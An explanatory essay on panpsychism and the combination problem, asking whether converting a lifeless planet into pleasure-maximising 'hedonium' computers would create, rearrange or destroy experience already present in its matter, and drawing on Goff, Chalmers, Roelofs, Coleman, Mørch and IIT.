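# Panpsychism and whether converting matter into computation destroys experience already there

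## Panpsychism and the idea of turning planets into happy computers

Panpsychism is the view that the most basic physical things have experience. Philosophers usually defend it as an account of human and animal minds, but it also bears on a proposal that a far-future civilization take apart a lifeless planet and rebuild the rock and metal as computers that feel intense pleasure and do nothing else. Most people who discuss such projects assume that the planet felt nothing, so the builders would be creating pleasure where there was no feeling. If panpsychism is true, the planet's matter already had experience, or the planet was part of something larger that did, and it is unclear what the rebuilding would do to that experience.

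Such a project would produce hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He also named its opposite, dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce pain. Some writers prefer "utilitronium", which can also cover matter arranged for some other ultimate good, such as satisfied preferences. Conversion means taking apart a planet or star and rebuilding its matter as computing hardware. An efficient builder of hedonium would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not require, so the finished machine might not remember anything or perceive its surroundings.

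A thing has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that thing. A subject is anything that has experience, whether or not it thinks or has any idea of itself. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Toothache has negative valence, relief has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall may have none.

Hedonium is possible only if computers can have experiences. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought they can, at least in principle. One consideration in favour was that if engineers gradually replaced a conscious brain with artificial parts, it would be odd for experience to disappear while thinking continued as before. An EA Forum post, *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, argues more directly from illusionism, which denies that experience is the immaterial thing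 it seems to be. On this view, a pain is a state of the brain rather than something separate that the brain produces, so pleasure can be made by arranging material correctly.

Anyone who thinks this way can easily conclude that a lifeless planet has no experience, because rock does not work like a brain. Most other views of consciousness support the same conclusion. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, survey the field and find no consensus on how to attribute consciousness, even among living things. But most of the scientific theories they cover tie experience to a special organization, such as the sharing of information across a brain or the self-maintenance of a living body, and a dead planet has neither. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, observe that the usual debates concern which animals' nervous systems support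 consciousness, so things without nervous systems hardly come up.

### The argument for panpsychism

The main argument starts from a limit of physics. Physicists describe mass by what massive things do: they resist acceleration and attract one another. They describe negative charge as a disposition to repel other negative charges and attract positive ones. The philosopher Philip Goff concludes in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that we learn from physics how an electron behaves, but not what philosophers call its intrinsic nature, or what it is apart from its behaviour.

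Brains consist of the same particles as everything else, so if there is no separate soul, experience belongs to the intrinsic nature of at least the matter in brains. It is also the only intrinsic nature we know. Matter outside brains could have the same general kind of nature, or some other nature we know nothing about. Goff thinks the first option is simpler and therefore more likely. He compares physics to an outline drawing of the world and argues that, having coloured in the brain with experience, we should colour in the rest "with the same pen".

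Bertrand Russell made the point about physics in 1927, and philosophers call the resulting position Russellian panpsychism. Its defenders hold that a very simple kind of experience plays the role of mass or charge in an electron. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) point out in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* that electrons would then be subjects by definition, since whatever undergoes an experience is a subject, however little the experience resembles ours.

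A companion argument concerns how minds could arise at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* sets out Thomas Nagel's version, from 1979, in four premises:

- Living things are wholly material, and any matter could in principle become part of one.
- Their mental states are real.
- Every property of a complex organism follows intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
- Mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical properties alone.

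If all four are true, basic matter must have further, non-physical properties from which minds follow. The conclusion extends to the lifeless planet because the iron in its core could have ended up in somebody's blood. Galen Strawson defended the third premise in 2006 with the example of liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but we can see why water flows once we know that its molecules slide past one another. Nobody can similarly explain the feeling of pain by the shapes and motions of particles, and Strawson took this to show that experience must already be present in basic matter.

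Nagel's premises support something weaker than that. The further properties might be ingredients of experience that are not themselves experience, a view called panprotopsychism. If these ingredients yield experience only in something like a brain or a suitable computer, the planet felt nothing before it was converted, and the ordinary assumption about hedonium still holds.

In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, David Chalmers (2013) presents panpsychism as a middle way between physicalism and dualism. Physicalists hold that the physical facts determine all the facts about experience, while dualists hold that experience is something basic over and above the physical. One argument against physicalism is that we can conceive, without contradiction, of a creature physically identical to a human being that has no experience. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts don't determine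 whether there is experience. Dualists, in turn, have difficulty explaining how a pain makes one's arm move, as it seems to. Most physicists expect every caused physical event to have a full physical explanation, which leaves nothing for a separate, non-physical pain to cause. A Russellian panpsychist can accept both arguments. On this view, experience is basic, so the behaviour that physicists describe does not entail it. But experience is also the thing that behaves in that way, so it has its effects within the physical world.

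Chalmers does not endorse panpsychism. He is not confident that it is true or that it is false, and he grants that his argument also supports panprotopsychism. He thinks the best reason to reject panpsychism is the combination problem, which is that nobody has explained how small experiences could combine into one mind like ours. His companion paper, *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, is about this problem.

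A standard objection challenges the opening step about physics. Dispositional essentialists hold that an electron has no nature beyond what it does, and if they are right, there is no gap for experience to fill. Panpsychists reply that this view leads to a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with flammability. We understand flammability because we know that it leads to burning. If burning is only a disposition towards some further thing, and that thing is another disposition, the explanation never reaches anything we could understand on its own, and not even an omniscient being could know what any property is. A dispositional essentialist can answer that the world may be a web of relations with nothing underneath. Chalmers calls views of this kind respectable and concedes that matter may have no hidden nature. Even if the regress argument succeeds, it shows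 only that matter has some nature of its own. The further claim that this nature is experience still depends on Goff's appeal to simplicity, which is a much weaker argument.

*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) objects that panpsychists need laws connecting physical states with experiences, and that it is unclear how anyone would state such laws, let alone confirm them. A civilization that wanted to know what a planet felt before dismantling it would have no instrument to measure this and would have to rely on arguments like the ones above. The more common complaint, that panpsychism is just crazy, is weaker. Goff notes that people once found it equally absurd that the Earth goes round the sun.

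### Which things are subjects

Panpsychists disagree about what the most basic physical things are. Micropsychists think they are very small things, such as electrons and quarks, and that each has its own simple experience. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than a human experience of redness, though he adds that we can say little more without a worked-out theory. Cosmopsychists think the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing. They usually add that small things exist and are as they are because of facts about the whole, which reverses the familiar picture of particles as building blocks. On this view, the universe need not be a god, or even think. Its experience might be "a gigantic mess", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

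A cosmopsychist can deny that electrons feel anything, as the nineteenth-century philosophers Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce did. This may help to explain why, in a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, a much smaller share counted particles as conscious than favoured panpsychism. *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, reports that about a quarter of the non-physicalists were panpsychists, but only 2% of respondents to a question about other minds counted particles as conscious.

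The other large disagreement is over medium-sized things such as rocks, plants, computers and planets. A panpsychist need not think that a rock has a mind. The rock's particles may each have experience without the rock having any, just as every member of a crowd can have a headache without the crowd having one. Panpsychists disagree about what it takes for a collection to be one subject, and Roelofs and Kuske describe a wide range of answers.

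Universalists hold that every physical thing and every collection of things is a subject. They argue that any line between collections that are unified enough and those that are not would be arbitrary. On their view, the planet, the rubble halfway through its conversion, and the finished hedonium computer are all subjects. Biopsychist panpsychists hold that, apart from the basic things themselves, only living organisms are subjects. If they are right, neither the planet nor the computer is a subject, and the builders have failed to make a happy mind even though every electron in the machine has experience.

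Other panpsychists use theories from the science of consciousness to decide when small experiences combine into a single mind. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how much a system's parts causally constrain one another as a whole, and panpsychists who draw on it hold that experiences combine only where this integration reaches a local peak. A plant would then be many conscious cells rather than one conscious thing, and whether a computer is a single subject would depend on how its physical parts act on each other. A panpsychist could instead require something like the human brain's system for sharing information widely among its parts, which a computer might have and a ball of rock would not. Panpsychists can therefore agree that all matter has experience but disagree about whether hedonium would be one enormous mind, many small ones, or no new mind at all.

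### Which experience matters morally

Even if the planet's matter has experience, the builders may have no duty to take it into account. To have moral status is to be the sort of thing that we can benefit or harm and to which we can have obligations. Sentientists hold that some form of experience is necessary and sufficient for moral status, and Roelofs and Kuske distinguish three versions of the view:

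- Broad sentientism: everything that can have experience of any kind has moral status, and nothing else does.
- Narrow sentientism: everything that can have experience with valence has moral status, and nothing else does.
- Motivational sentientism: a being has moral status if and only if it has experiences that give it, or present it with, reasons for action. Pleasure and pain qualify, but experiences without valence might qualify too.

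Gottlieb and Fischer describe an imaginary being, Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform, unmoving grey field. Broad sentientists have to count Grey as having moral status, but narrow sentientists do not, because nothing ever feels good or bad to Grey. Motivational sentientism is meant to cover another imaginary case, the "philosophical Vulcan", who feels no pleasure or pain but has goals that can be thwarted. Many people find it hard to believe that treating such a being like furniture would be fine.

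If hedonium feels the pleasures its designers intend, it has moral status on all three versions. The planet's status is less settled. If micropsychism and broad sentientism are both true, every electron in the planet has some moral status, though perhaps very little. For a narrow sentientist, the answer depends first on micro-valence, that is, whether basic particles already feel anything good or bad. If they don't, a panpsychist who is a narrow sentientist can agree that the planet is full of experience and still give it much the same moral status as everyone else does.

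### What conversion might do to existing experience

Converting a planet into a computer might not destroy the experience already there. The builders would melt rock, purify silicon and lay down circuits, but the electrons would remain electrons, and if they have experiences, those may survive too. Any pleasure the finished computer has would then either be added to those experiences or consist of them.

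Conversion might instead rearrange experience. The small experiences would continue, but those once scattered through a planet's mantle would become parts of one mind. The total amount of experience could stay the same while the number of larger subjects changed, along with what it is like to be them.

Converting a planet into hedonium might also reduce experience or end some of it. Some panpsychists hold that small subjects cease to exist when they form a larger one, so on their view a successful hedonium mind would replace the subjects that went into it. If the planet was itself a subject, as universalists believe, taking it apart would presumably end that subject whatever happens to its particles.

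Finally, conversion might change the valence of experience. Matter that felt neutral or faintly bad might come to feel good, as the builders want, but matter that already felt good might come to feel worse. These effects can occur together. For example, a single project could end the planet as a subject, leave every electron's experience unchanged, and produce a large, happy mind.

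## The view that small experiences add up to minds

Constitutive panpsychism is the view that larger minds consist of micro-experiences, the very simple experiences of basic particles. On this view, a toothache is nothing more than the experiences of a vast number of particles in someone's head and the relations between them, much as a wall is nothing more than its bricks and their arrangement. The micro-experiences still exist within the toothache, as the bricks do within the wall.

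If minds are like this, converting a planet into hedonium rearranges particles that already have experiences. It doesn't make experience from nothing or remove any of the ingredients of minds. The rearrangement could still create a happy mind, because, as Chalmers points out, constitutive panpsychists can let a mind depend partly on physical relations among its micro-experiences. The same particles might therefore make up an ecstatic mind in a computer but no significant mind in a ball of rock.

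The best argument for the view is that it can explain how minds affect the physical world. On Russellian panpsychism, micro-experiences have physical effects, and a pain that consists of micro-experiences has its effects through them. Emergent panpsychists hold instead that particles produce a new, larger mind under a special law of nature. Chalmers thinks they then have much the same trouble as dualists in explaining what the new mind could cause. Constitutive panpsychism also fits with minds developing gradually. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, note that neither evolution nor the growth of a foetus has an obvious moment at which "the lights turn on". Constitutive panpsychism does not require such a moment, because the ingredients of a mind have experience from the start.

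The main obstacle to the view is the combination problem.

### William James's objection

William James raised the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed together as tightly as possible, each would remain what it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no access to the others. A feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact. Some curious law might make it appear whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined telling twelve men one word each of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thought of his word, and however close together they stood, nobody would be thinking the whole sentence.

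James based part of his case on the claim that nothing ever combines. He thought that water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and that its apparently new properties are effects of those atoms on other things, such as our sense organs. If nothing combines, minds don't either. Few philosophers accept the premise, and Chalmers gives the argument little weight. The examples of the feelings and the men remain forceful without it, because we can see how bricks make a wall but not how feelings make a further feeling.

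Chalmers divides the combination problem into parts, of which these matter most for conversion:

- How could many micro-subjects make up one further subject?
- How could a few basic qualities yield every colour, smell, pain and pleasure that people feel? He calls this the palette problem.
- Why does the structure of experience differ so much from the physical structure of the brain?
- What sets a mind's boundaries, so that it takes in some particles and leaves out their neighbours?

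He adds that a solution has to answer all of these together, and that answers that work separately may not be compatible.

### Small subjects without a larger one

Goff (2009), in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, sharpened James's point with a creature he calls his itchy twin. The twin is physically identical to Goff, and every particle in him feels itchy, but there is no larger experience. When stabbed, he screams and runs away but feels no pain. He uses his eyes to find his way about but has no visual experience. Goff finds no contradiction in this. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts and the experiences of particles do not together guarantee a larger mind. In that case, hedonium could also run its program perfectly, and every electron in it could have its small experience, without there being a happy mind.

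In his later paper on phenomenal bonding, Goff sets out the argument in steps:

1. For any group of subjects, we can conceive of exactly those subjects, with exactly those experiences, and no further subject.
2. If we can conceive of something without contradiction, and we fully understand what we are conceiving of, then it is possible.
3. We do fully understand experiences, because having one reveals what it is.
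4. So any group of subjects could exist without a further subject.
5. So those subjects cannot account for the existence of a further subject.

The condition about full understanding is needed because we can sometimes conceive of things that are impossible. We can conceive of water that is not H2O, for example, because the everyday concept of water does not reveal what water is. Goff thinks concepts of experience are different, since someone who attends to a pain knows what it is for something to feel that way. He now uses this difference to distinguish minds from Lego towers. A philosopher can deny without contradiction that stacked bricks make up a further object. But the concept of a Lego brick does not reveal the brick's underlying nature, so it does not follow that there could be stacked bricks without a tower.

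Panpsychists can't easily reject the inference from conceivable to possible, because many of them rely on it to argue against physicalism. Another panpsychist argument, made by Strawson, is that experience could not intelligibly arise from particles that had none. Goff replied that if each of a billion particles in a brain feels slightly pained, it is just as mysterious why their arrangement should yield one more subject of experience.

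A better reply concerns the third step. We know what itches and pains are like, but nobody has had an electron's experience, and it may resemble nothing we know. Goff's reasoning would then apply to particles that felt itches, but perhaps not to real ones. Chalmers responds in this way to a related argument, that somebody who learned what it is like to be a quark might still be unable to work out what it is like to see red. He finds the argument inconclusive because we know so little about what a quark's experience would be. But this reply helps more with the qualities of experience than with its subjects. Whatever an electron feels, the feeling presumably belongs to that electron, and James's difficulty was how feelings that each belong to their own subject could add up to a further point of view.

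### Phenomenal bonding

Goff accepts the argument as far as the fourth step, but he thinks it shows only that subjects do not produce a further subject merely by existing. Similarly, the parts of an engine make an engine only when they are connected in the right way. Goff proposes that subjects produce a further subject when they stand in a relation called phenomenal bonding. We have no direct grasp of this relation because introspection acquaints each of us with only one subject, while perception and physics do not show us subjects. But we may know it under another description. Physicists describe distance and causation mathematically, and bonding might be what one of these relations is in itself, just as experience might be what charge is in itself.

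The effect of conversion would then depend on which relation bonds particles. If particles bond by being near each other, the planet's particles were already bonded, and conversion only changes the pattern. If bonding requires the dense causal interaction found in a brain, conversion creates bonds that the rock lacked.

Chalmers considers bonding one of the more promising approaches, but he raises a dilemma about boundaries. An obvious candidate for the bond is the relation between the sight and the sound of a passing car when one person experiences them together. This relation seems to spread. If the sight is experienced together with the sound, and the sound with a smell, then one subject experiences all three. Spatial and causal relations link everything in the universe, so if they are the bonds, there is one giant subject. If bonding does not spread, each linked pair of particles may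 form its own tiny subject, and nothing the size of a human mind results. A builder of hedonium needs a relation that links the particles in the processor and stops at the casing, and no basic physical relation seems to do that. The integration of information might, but it is not basic, so it would still have to be explained how simpler relations add up to it.

Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, calls phenomenal bonding "a mere black box". He thinks Goff specifies what an explanation of combination would have to achieve but doesn't provide one. Chemical bonds are different, because we can see from the structure of hydrogen and oxygen atoms why they share electrons. Coleman adds that micro-subjects don't help explain the new subject. If we may stipulate a relation that makes a subject out of them, we may equally stipulate one that makes a subject out of things with no experience.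 This is a serious objection, since explaining our experience was a main reason for attributing experience to particles.

Siddharth S (2024), in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?*, thinks Goff has skipped James's question of whether a subject can have other subjects as parts at all, which James doubted. Goff asks how subjects must be related to compose another one. A human subject seems to be a real unity with experiences that nobody else can have, and Siddharth argues that anyone who rejects this appearance has to explain what a composite subject would be. He admits that he has no rigorous defence of the appearance.

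*A Reply to S Siddharth's 'Against Phenomenal Bonding'* (Miller 2022) describes the opposing view that if you have a hundred experiences, parts of your brain have some of those same experiences. Miller also thinks we can observe bonding, because when you notice how your experiences are unified, you are noticing a relation between the smaller subjects that compose you. Siddharth answers that this is true only if you are already a composite subject, which is the point in dispute.

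Goff thinks that strict constitutive panpsychism, which holds that a larger mind is nothing over and above the smaller ones, cannot solve the combination problem, so he does not use bonding to defend it. In his own version, someone who understood bonding could see why a larger mind had to appear, but that mind would still be an addition to the world. A hedonium builder would then create a happy mind in addition to the micro-experiences, which would survive.

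### Qualities and structure

A builder who made a single subject out of silicon would still need it to feel pleasure. Physicists recognize only a handful of basic properties. If each is a kind of experience, everything that people feel must somehow come from that handful. Chalmers sees two main responses. Panpsychists can suppose that particles have a much larger range of qualities, but most of these would make no difference to what particles do, because physics has so few roles for them to fill. Or they can suppose that our experiences are mixtures of a few basic qualities.

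Roelofs, in *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, defends the idea that experiences can blend. A person who smells two unfamiliar things at once may notice only one blended smell. Similarly, seeing orange may be experiencing red and yellow together without being able to pick out either. Redness and mintiness could be blends of stranger ingredients that we never experience separately. If pleasure is also a blend, a machine could feel intense pleasure even if none of its particles felt any.

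Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, doubts the example of orange, because orange resembles red and yellow due to its place on the scale of hues, which does not show that it contains them. Coleman thinks the variety of our experiences is a greater obstacle than their number, since it is hard to imagine ingredients that make the smell of roses in one arrangement and the blue of the sky in another. He proposes that all qualities lie on a single continuum, as colours do. He thinks tastes and colours seem utterly unlike each other only because we lack the senses that would acquaint us with what lies between them, perhaps something like a shark's electric sense. His evidence is slight. He observes, for example, that a person falling asleep may be unable to tell whether a thump was a sound or a touch.

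Chalmers regards the mismatch between the structure of experience and the structure of the brain as one of the more powerful objections to constitutive Russellian panpsychism. On this view, micro-experiences should have the same structure as the physical properties they underlie, so a combination of them should be structured like a brain. But when you look at a landscape, your experience is laid out like a visual field, not like a mass of cells. Your experience of an even expanse of red also doesn't seem to consist of billions of separate experiences. Panpsychists can reply to this last point that introspection may reveal what redness is like without revealing what a particular experience of red consists of, but the difference in layout is harder to explain away.

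Chalmers thinks the best option is to say that experience has the structure of the information in the brain. The visual field, for example, corresponds to information that the brain carries about the scene. Whether he is right matters a great deal for hedonium, because if experience follows information, what a computer feels depends on the program it runs. If experience follows physical layout, the computer's experience has the structure of a lattice of silicon and metal, whatever the program. But Chalmers admits that panpsychists have trouble explaining why experience would follow information. In physical terms, the information in a brain is a rather arbitrary selection from its full structure, and micro-experiences are supposed to underlie all of that structure.

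### Whether everyone has a combination problem

Mendelovici argues that other theorists face similar difficulties. Someone who sees a flash and hears a bang usually has one experience that includes both, rather than just two experiences at once. Seeing a red square is more than seeing red and seeing a square, because the red fills the square. The thought that Lisa loves Sally differs from the thought that Sally loves Lisa, though both have the same elements. In each case mental parts seem to form a whole that is more than a list of them, and theorists of every kind have to explain how.

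When one person's experiences come together, we do not suppose that a separate small subject goes on having each of them, but constitutive panpsychism holds that a particle's experience belongs both to the particle and to the larger mind. Mendelovici replies that we cannot tell by introspection whether ordinary experiences also belong to smaller subjects. A flash and a bang experienced together would feel the same to you whether or not smaller subjects in your brain were also having each one alone. This weakens Siddharth's appeal to how human subjects seem, because a composite subject might seem that way to itself too. Panpsychists could also remove the apparent difference by accepting fusion, the view that micro-subjects cease to exist when they form a larger subject.

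Mendelovici is less confident about qualities. A quality that is both simple and a combination of others sounds like a contradiction, and people who are not panpsychists seem not to need one. The closest ordinary case she finds is a wine taster who gradually becomes able to experience new flavours that build on familiar ones. The likeness is loose, because the taster's old experiences may help to explain the new flavour without being present in it, whereas constitutive panpsychism requires the micro-experiences to be present now in a quality such as redness.

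She suggests that we don't know some key facts about how mental things combine. If so, our failure to understand combination is only weak evidence against panpsychism. But it isn't evidence for panpsychism, and a builder who accepted her suggestion would still not know which arrangements of matter make a mind.

### The planet as a composite subject

Roelofs answers that all of them do. The central principle, Experience Inheritance, is that whenever a part of something undergoes an experience, the whole undergoes the same experience. In the thesis *Combining Minds*, Roelofs allows for this by weakening the idea that experiences are private, so that a whole and its part can share an experience but two people with no parts in common cannot. In a further paper, Roelofs argues that overlapping subjects can make up a single consciousness without ceasing to exist as subjects.

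The result is universalism, the view that every collection of conscious things is itself conscious. Small changes could turn matter arranged like a brain into matter arranged like a table leg, so universalists find any exact line between subjects and other things arbitrary. Roelofs adds that a fuzzy line would not work either. It can be unclear whether someone is tall because we have never agreed on an exact cutoff, but each person's height is definite. If consciousness is as basic as mass, it doesn't depend on anything more basic in the way being tall depends on height, so nothing could make it unclear whether a thing is conscious. Roelofs therefore expects consciousness to behave like mass, which any collection has if its parts do.

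So the lifeless planet was already a composite subject before its conversion. It had the experiences of all its particles, but they were barely organized. Roelofs describes the kind of consciousness that is present everywhere as extremely simple, inert and unreflective, so the planet neither remembered nor attended to anything. The richer kind that interests us requires experiences in one part of a system to respond to, and help control, what happens in the rest. Systems have this responsiveness and control to different degrees, and conversion would add a great deal of both. But the builders would not be making a subject where there was none, because even the particles that end up in the first processor were jointly a subject while scattered through the planet's crust.

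It is less clear whether the builders would end a subject. If the planet-subject is a collection of particles, it survives, because the collection still exists after its particles are moved, but if it is a round, rocky body, it ends when that body does. Siddharth reports that Roelofs treats a whole as nothing over and above its parts, which favours survival.

Experience Inheritance also implies that if the builders switch on one small happy computer, the planet it stands on and the solar system both feel the same pleasure. This does not multiply the pleasure. Roelofs remarks that although you and your brain are both conscious, there is not twice as much consciousness as we thought.

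Most people find it incredible that a planet could be a subject. Roelofs and Buchanan reply that we recognize experience in other things only when it resembles our own. On their view, something that strikes us as conscious probably is, but something that doesn't may have experiences too unfamiliar for us to detect. If they are right, everyone's impression that a planet is dead is poor evidence that there is no experience in it.

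Chalmers has a more damaging objection. We can easily conceive of particles having their experiences while the whole inherits none of them, so reasoning about the particles could not show that the whole inherits them. Roelofs would have to reply that this is conceivable but impossible. Physicalists say the same about creatures physically identical to us but without experience, and many panpsychists find that reply unsatisfactory.

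### Views with fewer subjects

According to *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, most panpsychists do not count tables and heaps as subjects. Roelofs and Buchanan call such views restrictive. A constitutive panpsychist who holds a restrictive view will say that conversion leaves the micro-experiences in place but may create or end the larger subjects they make up.

Which subjects a conversion creates or destroys depends on the rule for how small experiences combine. Roelofs and Buchanan discuss a proposal by Itay Shani, who holds that a conscious system is a cohesive one that keeps its form through a balance of opposing forces. They object that this is too vague to distinguish a crystal from a brain. A star arguably qualifies, because its gravity balances the outward pressure of its hot gas, and if it does, dismantling it for hedonium would end a subject. Under IIT, a sufficiently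 large grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, even though it did nothing intelligent, so hedonium might not need to resemble a brain. A third possible rule is that a subject must have causal powers that go beyond those of its parts. A computer whose every operation follows from the workings of its components would fail this test, so converting matter into such computers would produce no happy mind, though human beings might fail the test too.

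Under any exact rule for when small experiences add up to a mind, a small physical change could create one. If a machine becomes a subject once its parts are sufficiently integrated, for example, the builders could at some point bring a vast mind into existence by connecting one more wire, although the machine would behave almost exactly as before. Roelofs and Buchanan object that the position of such a threshold would be arbitrary and that consciousness would seem to make no difference to what the machine does. They disagree about whether a theory should accept these consequences to avoid saying that rocks have minds.

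The objection is weaker if larger minds have effects of their own, as some emergent panpsychists believe. Goff points out that researchers could then look for systems whose behaviour they cannot predict from the behaviour of the parts. Constitutive panpsychists have no such test, because they hold that a larger mind does only what its parts do together.

### Panqualityism

Coleman denies that particles are subjects, so he does not have to explain how small subjects add up to a large one. On his view, panqualityism, matter has qualities like the redness we see or the sweetness we taste, but these exist unexperienced until something becomes aware of them. Panqualityism is a form of panprotopsychism, since the qualities are ingredients of experience and not themselves experiences.

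Coleman still has to explain awareness. He adopts David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state becomes conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it, which philosophers call a higher-order thought. To explain why a person experiences many qualities together, he proposes that one large thought covers them all. On this view, a mind's boundaries depend on how brains are wired, because your thoughts can represent states of your own brain in the right way but not states of someone else's. Coleman compares these systems of thoughts to spotlights on tiny areas of a universe full of qualities.

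If Coleman is right, conversion could create experience after all. The planet had qualities but no experience for the builders to rearrange or destroy, and a machine with the right higher-order thoughts would be a new subject. But if the builders wanted the machine to enjoy anything, they couldn't remove all capacity for self-monitoring to make it more efficient, because on Coleman's view nobody enjoys a pleasant quality unless a thought represents it.

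Panqualityists still need to explain how experience arises from things that have none. Chalmers thinks this is a challenge but not obviously hopeless. Experience may not follow from physical facts because physics describes only structure. Unexperienced qualities are more than structure, so experience might still follow from them. Chalmers's main objection is to Coleman's account of awareness, because we can conceive of a system that contains all the qualities, and in which the higher-order thoughts play their full causal role, but which is aware of nothing. Coleman denies that this refutes his view. If Chalmers is right, the builders could fill a machine with pleasant qualities and thoughts about them, and there might still be nobody who felt the pleasure.

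## The view that small subjects disappear when a larger mind forms

James assumed that his hundred feelings would all still exist when a feeling of the whole group appeared. Panpsychists who believe in fusion think instead that the small feelings cease to exist when they cause the larger one, which leaves one feeling instead of a hundred and one. If they are right, the micro-experiences that constitutive panpsychists expect to survive inside the happy machine would survive only if the machine did not become a single mind.

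### How small subjects would fuse

Emergent panpsychists usually suppose that a new mind exists alongside the micro-experiences that produced it, which leaves the new mind with nothing to cause. Mørch (2022), in *The fusion view of mental combination (and how IIT can help)*, points out that such a mind would also seem to come from nothing, because everything that produced it is still there. Both problems disappear if the larger mind replaces the smaller ones, because it then takes over their causal work and is the old experience in a new form. Lewtas (2017), in *Building minds*, similarly describes combination as a transformation that conserves consciousness.

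In *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, Seager (2010) describes a process called infusion, in which the parts pass their properties on to a whole and vanish into it. The result is a "large simple", which has extent but no parts. Seager's model is the black hole of classical physics. A black hole can form from any kind of matter, but its mass, charge and angular momentum then describe it completely. Seager suggests that a conscious mind is also a large simple. You can tell the sights in your experience from the sounds, but they are not separate parts that add up to it.

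Goff points out in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* that on Seager's version the particles themselves cease to exist when they fuse, while on Mørch's they go on existing. Mørch's particles depend on the whole, though we would normally expect the reverse. On both versions, there is no longer anything it is like to be one of the particles.

Mørch and Seager also disagree about whether fusion needs a new law of nature. Mørch thinks it happens under a fundamental law or through a basic power of the particles. Seager wants to avoid such laws, for much the same reason that Coleman objects to phenomenal bonding: a brute law could equally produce a mind from matter that felt nothing. So Seager requires the whole to follow intelligibly from its parts, as a black hole does. Physicists can work out a black hole's mass and charge from what went into it, but nobody can work out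 a pain from the experiences of particles. Until somebody can, infusion seems to need a brute law too. Goff thinks panpsychists can accept a brute law because they would still have only one basic kind of property, experience, while dualists have two.

### What fusion explains and what it costs

Fusion avoids the hardest part of the combination problem, which is explaining how a subject could have other subjects as parts, because a fused subject has no such parts. It also allows the experience of an even expanse of red to be as smooth as it seems, since that experience doesn't consist of billions of smaller ones. But a law of fusion would still have to explain which particles fuse and why the result is an experience of red rather than pain.

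According to Mørch, the main problem for the view is that physicists see no sign of fusion in the brain. On Russellian panpsychism, an electron's experience underlies its charge and mass. If the electron loses that experience on entering a brain, something else must underlie its charge there, and we might expect the electron to behave differently. As far as physicists can tell, it behaves exactly as it did before.

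Quantum entanglement may be evidence of fusion, because entangled particles have joint properties that do not reduce to their individual properties. But heat and noise in the brain tend to destroy entanglement. Seager concedes that there is little evidence of physical infusion in the brain, but replies that mental infusion could accompany something more ordinary, such as neurons firing in sync over a wide area. This reply keeps the view consistent with physics but leaves it without any particular support from physics.

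Goff poses a dilemma for the fusion view. If fusion changes the properties that underlie physics, it is puzzling that brains obey the same physical laws as everything else. If fusion leaves those properties unchanged, the fused mind should feel like a mass of tiny, unrelated sensations, and ours does not. A defender of fusion can reply that a different inner nature might play exactly the same causal role. That is possible, but it makes it look like a lucky coincidence that fused and unfused matter behave alike.

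### Goff's hybrid view

Goff himself proposes that larger subjects are new but have experiences that already existed. He illustrates this with a witch who passes each of her headaches to a passer-by. The passer-by gets the very same headache, not just a similar one, and the witch no longer has it. Similarly, a law of nature could create a new subject and transfer to it experiences that already belonged to something else.

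Goff rejects the idea that the new subject takes its experiences from its particles, because the subject would then receive only a collection of "pinpricks" without the relations between them. He gives the example of a person whose pain, itch, hunger and other feelings happen to occur in brain states arranged in a circle. This arrangement does not make the person experience a circle.

Goff therefore has new subjects inherit their experiences from a conscious universe, whose experience already has all the structure that physicists describe. He thinks this requires two laws, one fixing where new subjects appear and the other fixing which aspects of the universe's experience in that place they inherit. Most of the fine detail is left out. The universe keeps whatever a subject doesn't inherit, and regains the rest when the subject ceases to exist.

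This explains why physicists notice nothing when a mind appears, because the same properties still have the same effects and only their owner changes. For the builders of hedonium, it means that a happy machine could be a new subject without any micro-subject having to end. But nobody has stated the two laws. Goff describes only what they would have to achieve, and leaves scientists to discover the physical conditions under which subjects appear.

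### Integrated information theory

Fusion theorists also need to know those conditions, and integrated information theory (IIT) offers an answer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed IIT as a theory of human consciousness. Its central measure, phi, combines information and integration, which Mørch (2018) explains without the mathematics in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?* Information is how much you can learn from a system's present state about its state a moment ago and a moment from now. Integration is how much of that information depends on the parts influencing one another. To measure it, you divide the system in two, block all influence from one half to the other, and see how much information is lost. Phi depends on the division that loses the least.

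Two switches that each copy the other's position every second have some phi, because if you block either one's influence on the other, you can no longer fully predict what the pair will do. If the first switch controls the second but the second has no effect on the first, phi is zero, because blocking influence from the second to the first changes nothing. For the same reason, a network in which signals travel only forwards has no phi, however large it is and whatever it can do.

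Phi can also be low in something very complicated. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give the example of the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and has 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons. People who lose most of it move clumsily and slur their speech, but they do not report being less conscious. Tononi and Koch think this is because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting them apart would make little difference.

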